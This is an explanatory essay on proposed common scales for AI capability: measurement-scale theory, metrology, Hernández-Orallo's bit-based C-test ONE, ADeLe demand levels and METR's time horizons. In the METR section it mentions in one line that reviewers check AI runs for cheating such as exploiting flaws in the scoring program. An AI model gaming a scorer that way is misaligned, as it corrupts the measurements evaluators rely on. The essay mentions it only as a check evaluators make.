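# Proposed common scales and units for measuring AI capability

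## What a unit of AI capability would have to provide

Researchers usually measure what an AI system can do with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The result is a percentage that can be compared only with other scores on the same benchmark. If one system solves 80% of the tasks on one test and another solves 40% on a different test, it is impossible to tell from the scores which system is more capable, because the tests may differ in difficulty. Benchmarks also don't provide a continuous record of progress. As systems improve, a benchmark becomes saturated, meaning that the best systems all score too high for the test to separate them. Researchers then move to a harder benchmark, where scores start low again.

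Comparing AI systems with people does not solve this. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that a human score on a test loses most of its use once a harder test replaces that test. The score also depends heavily on which people took the test, often whoever was easy to recruit. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) describes AI evaluation as a collection of practices whose results mostly cannot be compared.

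Several groups have therefore proposed common scales on which any AI system could be placed, whichever tests it took. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo expressed the difficulty of tasks in bits, and the ADeLe framework, which grew from the same research programme, rates how much of each capability a task demands. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long people need to complete them. The research group Epoch AI statistically combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Each approach produces numbers, and how much one can conclude from them depends on the kind of scale they form.

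### Order, intervals and ratios

The standard classification of measurement scales comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. A British scientific committee had spent seven years debating whether human sensation could be measured, without agreeing on what "measure" meant. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) proposed calling any assignment of numerals by rule a measurement, and classifying scales by which changes to the numerals preserve the information the scale carries. Temperature illustrates the three of his scale types that matter here.

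An *ordinal* scale gives only the order of things, such as that a bath is warmer than the sea and the sea is warmer than snow. The labels 1, 2, 3 work as well as 1, 10, 500 because only their order carries information. Stevens classed the hardness of minerals as ordinal, along with most of the scales that psychologists used, including intelligence tests.

Celsius is an *interval* scale, meaning that equal steps represent equal differences in temperature but the zero is a convention. Converting from one interval scale to another requires multiplying by a constant and adding a constant (x′ = ax + b), which preserves comparisons between differences. The rise from 20 to 30 °C is half the rise from 100 to 120 °C, and it is still half in Fahrenheit (18 degrees against 36). The conversion does not preserve ratios between the temperatures themselves, so 60 °C is not twice as hot as 30 °C. In Fahrenheit,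 the same temperatures are 140 and 86 degrees, a ratio of about 1.6.

The kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so it is a *ratio* scale, meaning its values can be converted only by multiplying them by a constant (x′ = ax). The two temperatures are about 333 and 303 kelvins, so one is about 10% higher than the other.

Claims about AI also differ in the kind of scale they require. "System A is better than system B at programming" requires only order. "Progress is speeding up" compares one difference with another, so it requires equal intervals. Suppose the best available system scores 20, 40 and 60 in three successive years, so that progress looks steady. Squaring the scores gives 400, 1,600 and 3,600, with gains of 1,200 and then 2,000, and progress seems to accelerate. If the scale supports nothing beyond order, the squared scores are as legitimate as the originals, and the question of whether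 progress sped up has no answer. By Stevens's test, a scale that still serves its purpose after its values are squared is not an interval scale. "Twice as capable" also requires a true zero, as does "capability is growing exponentially", which means that capability multiplies by the same factor each year.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* discusses at length the problem of inferring capability from benchmark scores. A score is already on a ratio scale, in a sense, since 40% is exactly twice as many right answers as 20%. But few people care about the number of right answers except as a measure of capability, and using it that way can badly distort the differences between systems. A system that scores zero on a hard test may still have some of the capability being tested, and one that scores 100% may not have mastered the subject. Someone who gets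 six questions out of ten right, where a friend gets four, is probably better at mathematics, but hardly 50% better. Scores usually preserve the order of capabilities, but they preserve intervals and ratios only when the relation between score and capability is close to a law, as in sprinting, where a runner who needs 20 seconds for 100 metres really is about half as fast as a professional.

It may not even be possible to rank AI systems in a single order of capability. Perrier notes that one system may beat another on some tasks and lose on others, in which case an accurate scale would need several dimensions.

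### Units, calibration and traceability

Stevens's scheme covers what the numbers mean, but not how two laboratories, or the same laboratory ten years apart, can be sure that their numbers mean the same thing. Metrology, the science of measurement, addresses this question and has an official international vocabulary.

The *Quantities and units* chapter of ISO's vocabulary defines a unit as a quantity that people adopt by convention and compare with other quantities of the same kind, expressing the ratio as a number. A table three metres long is three times as long as one metre. ISO concludes that ordinal quantities therefore have no units. Its examples include the octane number of petrol and a patient's rating of abdominal pain from zero to five. On that pain scale, a four is not twice a two, and the step from two to three need not equal the step from three to four.

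After a unit is defined, instruments still have to be calibrated to it. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the standard vocabulary of metrology, defines calibration as a two-step operation. The first step relates the known values of measurement standards to an instrument's readings of those standards, including the uncertainties in both. The second uses that relation to convert later readings into measurement results.

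Under the JCGM's definition of *metrological traceability*, a measurement result is traceable if it can be related to a reference through "a documented unbroken chain of calibrations", each of which contributes to the uncertainty.

A thermometer in a vaccine refrigerator illustrates such a chain. A technician calibrates it against a reference thermometer at a testing laboratory, which was itself calibrated at a national measurement institute. According to CEOS (an international committee on Earth-observation satellites), such an institute maintains the highest level of standards in its country. The institute realises the kelvin physically by preparing fixed points, such as the triple point of water (273.16 kelvins, where ice, liquid and vapour coexist), and interpolating between them by an agreed procedure. Each calibration has a certificate, so anyone who doubts a reading can trace it back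 to the institute. Suppose the institute's uncertainty is 0.01 degrees, the laboratory's comparison adds 0.03 and the refrigerator thermometer adds 0.1. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty of the reading is the square root of the sum of the squares of these figures, or about 0.105 degrees.

Two of JCGM's notes to the definition bear on AI. First, a description of the reference must include when it was used, which is a serious requirement if the reference is a language model or test set that its maker may revise within months. Second, traceability does not guarantee a small uncertainty or freedom from mistakes, so a result can be fully traceable even if its scale was badly chosen.

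A unit does not have to begin with a deep fact about nature. Romero and colleagues note that the metre began as an agreed fraction (one ten-millionth) of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. Their other example is James Watt's horsepower, which puts a mill and a light bulb on one scale of power. Horses differ, so a unit that depended on a particular horse would have been a poor one, but engineers now define horsepower as a fixed number of watts, about 746. The arbitrary choice of a horse did no lasting harm, partly because power has a true zero, so any agreed amount of it could serve as the unit.

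Metrologists have only begun to look at AI. At a workshop in November 2025, a JCGM working group concluded that metrologists and AI researchers need a shared terminology, according to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026). *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, lists metrology for AI risk assessment as an open area of research.

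### Is capability a quantity at all?

Horsepower measures a physical quantity, power. The psychologist Joel Michell has argued for decades that his own discipline never checked whether it had a quantity to measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, he charges that psychometricians (the people who build mental tests) assume that attributes such as intelligence have quantitative structure, make no serious attempt to test this, and hide the omission behind a loose definition of measurement. Stevens's definition, which accepts any consistent rule, is very loose. The same charge applies to AI. A formula that returns 143.2 for some system does not establish that there is an amount of anything for the number to represent.

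Measurement theorists know roughly how to test whether an attribute is quantitative. In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that one can construct additive scales for two attributes from their joint effect alone, provided that the ordering of the outcomes meets certain conditions. For example, one could construct scales for the temperature and pressure of a gas from its volume. For AI, the attributes would be a system's ability and a task's difficulty, and the joint effect would be the chance of success. One condition is that if a task is harder than another for some system, it must not be easier for any other system. Two systems with opposite strengths violate this condition. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied to Michell that psychometricians do test whether an attribute is quantitative, by fitting a statistical model that assumes it is and counting a good fit as indirect confirmation.

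Another reply comes from the history of the thermometer. Early thermometers relied on the expansion of a liquid, and the expansion rates of different liquids are not proportional to one another, so temperature steps that are equal on a mercury scale are unequal on an alcohol scale. The physicist Ernst Mach held that the question of which liquid expands evenly has no answer until people choose a standard liquid, because before that choice "equal steps of temperature" means nothing. Yet temperature is now a textbook ratio scale. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher of science Hasok Chang described how this happened. Investigators started with conventional scales, used them to find regularities, and used those regularities to correct the scales, over many rounds, until thermodynamics supplied a zero and a meaning for equal steps.

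This answers Michell only in part. It removes the objection to trying, by showing that a scale can start as a convention, but it does not show that any scale of AI capability is as well founded as the kelvin. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* lists reasons for doubt: thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed only slightly, whereas measures of AI progress produce curves of different shapes, and AI has few counterparts to the freezing and boiling points, which anyone could reproduce to check a thermometer. That seems right as a description of the present, though the thermometer also took a long time to develop.

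### The success curve and its 50% point

The proposals differ in where they get their numbers, but all of them make use of one picture. Arrange tasks from easy to hard and plot how often a system succeeds at each difficulty. The result usually resembles a stretched S, high on the left and low on the right. Researchers describe it with a logistic function:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

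Here *s* sets how steeply the curve falls. When difficulty equals ability, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. The difficulty at this 50% point usually serves as the measure of the system's ability. Romero and colleagues cite evidence for the curve's shape from tasks as simple as addition and anagrams.

Take two invented systems, A with an ability of 4 and B with an ability of 5, and let *s* be 1.5 for both.

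| Difficulty of the tasks | System A succeeds | System B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 82% | 95% |
| 4 | 50% | 82% |
| 5 | 18% | 50% |
| 6 | 5% | 18% |

On a benchmark of difficulty 2 tasks, B leads A by four points, and the test is close to saturation. On tasks of difficulty 4, B leads by 32 points, although the gap in ability is the same. If A takes a test of difficulty 3 and B takes one of difficulty 5, A scores 82% and B scores 50%, even though B is more capable. Knowing the difficulty of each test explains why these percentages are not directly comparable.

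The choice of one half is a convention. A user who needs reliability might prefer the difficulty at which a system succeeds 80% of the time, which for A is about 3.1.

Within the model, equal steps on this scale have a meaning, because each extra unit of difficulty divides the odds of success by about 4.5. But adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no predicted chance, since only the difference enters the formula. Doubling them all and halving *s* also leaves the predictions unchanged. The curve alone therefore fixes neither a zero nor a unit, and these must come from elsewhere, such as a computer program, a rating guide, a stopwatch or an agreed pair of reference systems.

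Michell also noticed that if every system below a task's threshold always failed and every system above it always succeeded, the results would show that one system passes the ten easiest tasks and another only nine, but not how far apart the tasks are. All the information about distances comes from tasks that systems pass only some of the time. It seems suspicious that a scale's intervals would disappear if the test became perfectly sharp. One possible answer is that a gradual curve carries more information than a sharp threshold, but this works only if the randomness belongs to the system's ability and not to noise in the test.

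### Five questions for each proposal

1. **What does the scale measure?** It may be a property of the tasks, of the systems, or of people who attempt the same tasks, and each of these stands at some distance from capability itself.
2. **What fixes the zero and the unit?** The answer decides which claims the scale can support, from "better" through "speeding up" to "twice as capable".
3. **What is the reference, and who keeps it stable?** For the kelvin the answer is a set of fixed points and the national institutes that reproduce them.
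4. **Does a system's value change when the tasks, the humans or the other models change?** The temperature of a bath does not depend on which other baths someone has measured.
5. **Do the makers state the uncertainty?** A margin for the luck of the draw among tasks is the easy part. Errors in the difficulties themselves, and in the choice of curve, belong in it as well.

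## Hernández-Orallo's scales of task demand: bits and ADeLe levels

Placing a system on a success curve requires a difficulty for every task. These difficulties usually come from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' abilities and items' difficulties together, based on which items each test-taker answered correctly. This works tolerably for people because the human population changes slowly, but the population of AI systems is not stable. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, mention two studies, a few months apart, that searched language models' benchmark results for underlying capabilities. One found three capabilities and the other found a single general one, most likely because they had sampled different models.

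José Hernández-Orallo has worked for almost thirty years on an alternative scale based on what a task requires, so that a system's value does not depend on which other systems took the test. In his book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), he argued that humans, animals and machines need a common science of measurement, and that human testing cannot supply its scale. An IQ of 130 locates a person among other people, so it means nothing for a crow or a chess program. But one can also derive a task's difficulty from how much computation it takes to find a solution, which is the same whoever attempts the task. The idea goes back to the C-test, which he built with Neus Minaya-Collado in 1998.

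### Difficulty in bits

Each C-test item was a series of letters to continue, as in some IQ tests, but the series came from short computer programs. A series was included only if all its short explanations gave the same next letter. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) gives a, b, b, c, c as an example of a series that would be excluded. The rule "write the nth letter n times" continues it with another c, while "one a, then every letter twice" continues it with d. Both rules are about equally short, so neither answer is wrong.

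The difficulty of a series depends on the program behind it. The computer scientist Leonid Levin devised a measure, known as Kt, that counts both the length of a program and its running time:

Kt = program length in bits + log₂(number of steps the program runs)

A task's value comes from the program that makes this sum smallest. The sum reflects how long a search would take for someone who knows nothing about the series and tries every possible program, giving the short ones more time. There are 2²⁰ 20-bit programs. If the right one runs for 1,024 steps, finding it takes up to 2²⁰ × 1,024 = 2³⁰ steps, or about a billion. Kt is the base-2 logarithm of that number, 20 + 10 = 30 bits.

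Each added bit doubles the length of the search. A 31-bit task takes up to two billion steps, and a 60-bit task takes about a billion times as many steps as a 30-bit task, not twice as many. The scale's zero is an empty program that runs for one step, and its unit is one doubling. Hernández-Orallo treats Kt as an upper bound on difficulty because real solvers do not search blindly.

The main weakness is that a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. In theory, the shortest programs for the same output on two general-purpose machines differ in length by at most a constant. But that constant can be as large as a program that translates one machine's language into the other's, which would dwarf a 30-bit series. The 1998 test also used a minimal machine with no built-in facts about the world, so even the months of the year would be a long, arbitrary string of letters.

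### Language models as reference machines

C-test ONE, which Hernández-Orallo published in October 2026, uses small language models as reference machines. A program is now a phrase in English, such as a hint about the rule behind a series. Its length in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the reference machine assigns to the phrase given the visible part of the series, so a phrase with a probability of 1 in 1,024 is 10 bits long. The running time is the number of tokens (word fragments) the machine uses to produce the continuation.

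One item interleaves Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week. The 13 terms shown include only four of the five tastes. Both without a hint and with the hint "basic tastes", the reference machine Qwen3-14B (a model with 14 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba) went back to "sweet" after the fourth taste. With the hint "5 basic tastes", which adds 31.6 bits to the item's difficulty, it got the next 20 terms right, using 1,184 tokens. The base-2 logarithm of 1,184 adds another 10.2 bits, for a total of 41.8. Twelve language models each tried to continue the series three times without a hint. They succeeded in 14 of 36 attempts, and the most common mistake was leaving out umami.

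A weak machine can set problems for much stronger ones in this way, because following a rule is easier than discovering it. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash composed 151 items. Qwen3-14B certified 51 of them, meaning that they passed checks for consistency and rival rules and that Qwen3-14B could continue the series with a suitable description. The difficulties of these 51 items correlate at −0.79 with the twelve models' success. Among the ten models that appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, ability (the model's 50% point) correlates at +0.76 with the index value.

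These are rank correlations, so they are evidence about order, not about intervals or ratios. They also give little reason to prefer Levin's formula to simpler measures. Leaving out running time changes the correlation only from −0.79 to −0.78, and counting the characters in a description of the rule gives about −0.7. Hernández-Orallo expects running time to matter more for tasks that take far more reasoning. So far, the evidence supports the broader idea that a series is harder when its rule takes longer to describe.

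### Changing the reference machine

Hernández-Orallo claims that the bits form a ratio scale. He repeated the measurements with two other reference machines, the smaller Qwen3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, so readers can check how the values change. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026 and the strongest of the twelve. The 50% points are the midpoints between the other two figures, since a logistic curve is symmetrical.

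| Reference machine | Hardest certified item | Two-thirds success | 50% point | One-third success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 190 bits | 194 bits | about 239 bits | 283 bits |
| Qwen3-14B | 380 bits | 129 bits | about 160 bits | 190 bits |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 187 bits | 125 bits | about 152 bits | 178 bits |

Values can differ between machines without causing a problem if abilities on one machine are all the same multiple of abilities on another. In an appendix, Hernández-Orallo finds roughly this pattern. Abilities under Qwen3-8B are about 1.46 times those under Qwen3-14B, and abilities under Phi-4-reasoning are about the same as under Qwen3-14B. The lines he fitted between the machines have intercepts at most 7 bits from zero, which is within the margin of error. He calls this "just an empirical check" and leaves a fuller test to future work.

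The check is encouraging, but it may not settle the matter. On the Qwen3-8B scale, all three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are extrapolations because they lie beyond the hardest item. By the same midpoint calculation, at least four other models also have 50% points beyond that item, and the factor of 1.46 depends partly on them. Two very weak models with abilities near zero also help keep the lines close to the origin, and without them the margins of error widen.

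A more serious problem is that the difficulty of individual items does not change by the same factor from one machine to another, as it would if the machines differed only in their unit. One item has a difficulty of 11 bits on Qwen3-14B and 84 on Phi-4-reasoning, while another has 97 and 12. One machine detects a pattern without help where the other needs a long hint. These differences partly cancel out over a whole set of items, so a system's ability varies much less between machines than the difficulty of any one task does. The bits may therefore behave like a ratio scale for abilities, at least between machines of similar size, but not yet for tasks.

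### ADeLe's demand levels

ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels") covers any task in text form, whereas C-test ONE covers only series. It uses ratings instead of program length. Hernández-Orallo is one of its authors, and ADeLe's list of cognitive capabilities goes back to the surveys of human, animal and machine abilities in *The Measure of All Minds*.

ADeLe rates tasks with 18 rubrics. Eleven cover cognitive capabilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover atypicality (how unusual a task is) and volume (the logarithm of the time a competent person needs), which can make a task harder without making it more intellectually demanding. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to "5 and above", with three sample tasks per level. In a well-known psychological puzzle, the solver must work out that Sally will look for her marble where she left it,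 because she did not see Anne move it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every rubric. In a preprint with the same title as the 2026 *Nature* paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) compared its ratings with those of five people on a sample of questions. Agreement among the people averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the levels the five people settled on together.

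The levels are also meant to correspond to success rates in the human population. At level 3, a random group of 10³ people should have about a 95% chance of containing at least one person who succeeds, which implies a success rate of about 0.3%. At level 2, the group has 100 people and the rate is about 3%, so success becomes about ten times rarer with each level. The comparison stops working at around level 10, where the group would need ten billion people, more than are alive.

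A system has a separate ability for each dimension, which is again the 50% point of a success curve. To draw the curve for knowledge of the natural sciences, Zhou and colleagues kept only questions on which no other demand was higher, since otherwise a failure might be due to, say, difficult mathematics. For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, this left 3,785 questions and gave an ability of 4.3. The model scored 62% on those questions. Adding 500 copies of every level 5 question would lower the score to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3.

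If the ratings capture what makes tasks hard, they should help predict success on unfamiliar tasks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the *Nature* paper, puts the accuracy of such predictions at about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. GPT-4o answers 71% of ADeLe's questions correctly, so always predicting success would be right 71% of the time on that set. The supplement to the *Nature* paper reports a test of a simplified predictor that uses six of the ratings. Zhou and colleagues paired questions that GPT-4o had solved with questions that it had failed, and measured how often the predictor gave the solved one the higher chance of success. Guessing would do this for 50% of pairs, while the predictor did it for 86% on familiar tasks, 83% on new tasks and 81% on new benchmarks.

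This is a practical achievement, but it is weaker evidence for the scale than it seems. The predictor is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that split only on whether a rating is above or below some threshold. Squaring every demand level would barely change its predictions, so its success requires only an ordinal scale. Zhou and colleagues also found that atypicality, volume and the ease of guessing the answer predict success fairly well on their own. Some of the predictive power therefore comes from how benchmark designers write questions.

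### Whether a level means the same thing on every dimension

The ADeLe paper describes its levels as ratio scales and plots all 18 abilities on a single chart. Readers may conclude from such a chart that a system is better at reasoning than at natural science, for example, but such comparisons are sound only if levels are equivalent across dimensions.

Romero and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ADeLe, tested the tenfold rule with questions from five collections of human test results, including the PISA tests for 15-year-olds. They rated the questions with ADeLe's rubrics and estimated what share of the world's population would answer each one correctly. Under the rule, that share would fall by a factor of ten with each level. The factors they found vary widely. The last column of the table converts them into knowledge levels by dividing the logarithm of each factor by the logarithm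 of the factor for knowledge.

| Dimension | Factor by which success falls per level | One level in knowledge levels |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 2.1 |
| Attention | 17 | 1.8 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 0.3 |

One step in volume is thus worth about 2.1 steps in knowledge and about seven in comprehension. Romero and colleagues round the factor for comprehension to 1, which would mean that a higher level makes no difference. The dimensions also have different zero points. If the fitted lines are extended down to level 0, the difficulties for volume and spatial reasoning differ by more than a factor of 100. Converting levels from one dimension to another therefore requires an added constant as well as a multiplier, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

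The new factors are themselves uncertain, because language models estimated the world's success rates. Romero and colleagues tested the models by giving them the results of a subgroup, such as one country or age group, and asking for the results of the full sample. The mean error was 3–4 percentage points on ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests, and 12–16 points on TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. Using the subgroup's rate unadjusted gives an error of about 13 points on TIMSS, so the language models added little or nothing there.

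No one has true worldwide figures to check the final estimates against, and the models disagreed about them. On TIMSS questions, one model's world estimates differed from the pupils' actual results by 9 points on average, while the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45 points. This makes 32 and 5.1 unreliable as exact conversion factors. Still, the tenfold rule began as a rule of thumb, and the one attempt to check it produced nothing close to a common unit.

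### How the two scales answer the five questions

Both scales measure a property of tasks and infer a system's ability from it. In C-test ONE, the property is the difficulty of finding the pattern in a series, a task quite different from most of what people want AI to do. ADeLe is closer to what people usually mean by capability, but it gives 18 numbers, and there is no agreed way to combine them.

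The bit is a well-defined unit once one has chosen a reference machine. ADeLe's level is also defined, but so far the data do not match the definition. Level 0 means that a task does not make a given demand, which is a reasonable starting point for tasks. For systems, the zero is partly an artefact of the calculation. Zhou and colleagues compute ability as the area under the success curve, which cannot be negative, although weak models can fail often even at level 0.

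C-test ONE has a more stable reference than ADeLe. The weights of Qwen3-14B are public, so anyone can store the exact file and repeat a measurement with the same settings. ADeLe's ratings came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI can alter or withdraw. The rubrics are public, so people or other models can apply them, though with some loss of consistency. ADeLe's levels also depend on the human population, which changes as schooling spreads and people age. Romero and colleagues dealt with this by asking about the world's population in 2025.

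Both scales stay the same when new AI systems appear, as intended. Changing the tasks matters more. Zhou and colleagues cut ADeLe to 6,179 questions and got similar ability profiles, which is encouraging. But they acknowledge that keeping only questions where one demand dominates makes the measured abilities depend on how demands combine in a particular set of questions. In C-test ONE, each reference machine certifies a different selection of items, so changing the reference machine also changes the test.

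Hernández-Orallo reports margins of error for his main results, and some are very wide. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of the ten items above 190 bits in most of its attempts, which is compatible with a true rate from 3% to 56%. The margins do not cover errors in the items' difficulties. For the item with the five tastes, the procedure never tested two hints with fewer bits, and if either had worked, the item's difficulty would have been below 41.8 bits.

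ADeLe's ability estimates are least certain for the strongest systems. Its ratings of task demand stop at "5 and above", while its charts of ability run to 8. To complete the curves, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point at level 20, where they assume every system fails, and give it half of the weight in the fit. Ability estimates well above 5 therefore depend heavily on that assumption.

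## METR's time horizon: capability in units of human working time

METR bases its entire scale on how long tasks take people, while ADeLe uses the time a competent person needs for only one of its 18 ratings. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it, and a system's ability by the length of the tasks at which it succeeds half the time. METR calls this length the 50% time horizon. It is measured in minutes and hours, so people can understand it without learning about rubrics or reference machines, but it is easy to misread.

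### From timed contractors to a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates with new results, explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do tasks from those fields as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years of experience on average and generally receive the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. The tasks take anywhere from seconds to a day or more. One example in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* is speeding up a Python program with a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours. A program scores the results.

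A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that suits times that differ by factors. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, twice the shorter time and half the longer one. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the typical number of human attempts at about four per task. METR used an expert's value for the 29% of tasks that had no usable human times, for example because too few people succeeded.

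Each AI system then attempts every task, usually six to eight times, within limits on time and on the amount of text it can process. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Finally, METR fits a success curve, using the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, and takes the human time at which the curve predicts 50% success as the system's horizon.

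The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system spends on them. Systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

### What a two-hour horizon means

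Alex Barry gives the formula for the curve in a research note for METR:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ is the logistic function and β is the steepness of the success curve. The logarithm of the horizon *h* is the ability, and the logarithm of the task's length *t* is the difficulty.

A hypothetical system has a horizon of 120 minutes and a β of 0.6, using base-2 logarithms. It has an even chance of completing a 120-minute task. For an 80% chance, the expression inside σ has to equal about 1.39, so log h − log t has to be 1.39 / 0.6, or about 2.3. The task length must therefore be the horizon halved about 2.3 times, or about 24 minutes. For a 99% chance, the task must be about 36 seconds long. A horizon therefore means little without its success rate. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% but not for 99%, which would require many more very short tasks and be much more sensitive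 to broken ones.

A system with a two-hour horizon may consistently succeed at some two-hour tasks and consistently fail at others, rather than having an even chance at each. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With an even chance at each task, six attempts would all have had the same result for only about 3% of the tasks.

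Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 systems. If METR's curve were right and attempts were independent, all of a system's attempts at a task should have the same result in about 60% of cases, but they did in 83%. Much of the apparent randomness in the curve therefore comes from differences between tasks that take people equally long. Some two-hour tasks are easy for GPT-5 and others are too hard, so a test with a different mix of two-hour tasks could give GPT-5 a different horizon.

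### Versions, corrections and the 16-hour limit

METR introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which reported that the time a task takes humans strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. METR estimated at the time that horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the estimates changed somewhat. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the new data, put recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

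In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had penalized steep curves. The penalty made all the curves slightly too flat, which raised the 50% points of strong models. Removing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

The mistake prompted Barry to test other choices in the analysis. The effects were largest for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes.

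| Change to the analysis | Effect on the longest 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Other reasonable curves | up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Capping task lengths at eight hours | 10–15% lower |
| Correcting for errors in human times | perhaps 30% lower, possibly 0–60% |

These changes mostly leave the results within METR's published margins of error, but only because the margins are so wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is wide because there are few very long tasks and the human completion times for them are more often guesses.

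Almost all of the effect of leaving out public tasks came from five machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, so Opus 4.6 may simply be good at that kind of work. Even so, five of the 228 tasks accounted for almost five hours of the model's horizon.

Another of Barry's tests showed a flaw in the fitted curve, which can lower a system's horizon when its performance improves. When he altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures at easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length. Using one slope for all systems reduces the problem, and in Barry's tests it also predicted held-out results best.

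By May 2026, METR's tasks were no longer hard enough to measure every model reliably. METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to be at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long.

In November 2026, METR published results from a new set of tasks that includes much longer and more open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are still doubling about every 3.6 months.

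### Whether an hour of human work is a stable unit

How long a task takes depends partly on who does it. METR once gave its contractors maintenance tasks from its own codebase. Its own engineers, who knew the code, were about ten times faster, according to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take one of those engineers about 12 minutes. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project.

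Knowing the code probably saves maintainers more time on some tasks than on others. If so, no single factor converts their hours into those of people who don't know the code. If maintainers were ten times faster at every task, timing them instead would only change the unit, shrinking all horizons tenfold and leaving the doubling time the same.

Even within METR's pool of contractors, times vary a lot. Barry estimates that 80% of individual times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are probably too long on average, since tasks whose lengths were overstated are more likely to rank among the longest. This would inflate the horizons of the best systems.

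METR's treatment of human failures has the opposite effect, lowering the estimated horizons. METR averages only the times of successful attempts, although people who failed would presumably have needed longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. If everyone METR timed were faster or slower than usual by a typical difference between individuals, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

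The rate of growth is therefore much better established than any particular horizon, though it could still be biased. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded lengths of those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than METR's figures suggest. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias with the public data.

METR could fix its unit by convention, as engineers did with horsepower, and treat its existing list of task lengths as the definition of the scale, regardless of who produced them. That would work for the tasks on the list, but comparable people would still have to be timed on each new task. *BRIDGE* (2026) calls this a major obstacle because human studies cannot keep up with new benchmarks. It proposes estimating difficulty from AI models' results and converting it into human time. This requires less human testing, but a task's length would then depend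 partly on which models had attempted it.

### Other domains and messier tasks

METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, but the horizons differed in length. It expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A system therefore has many horizons, and the published one applies mainly to software.

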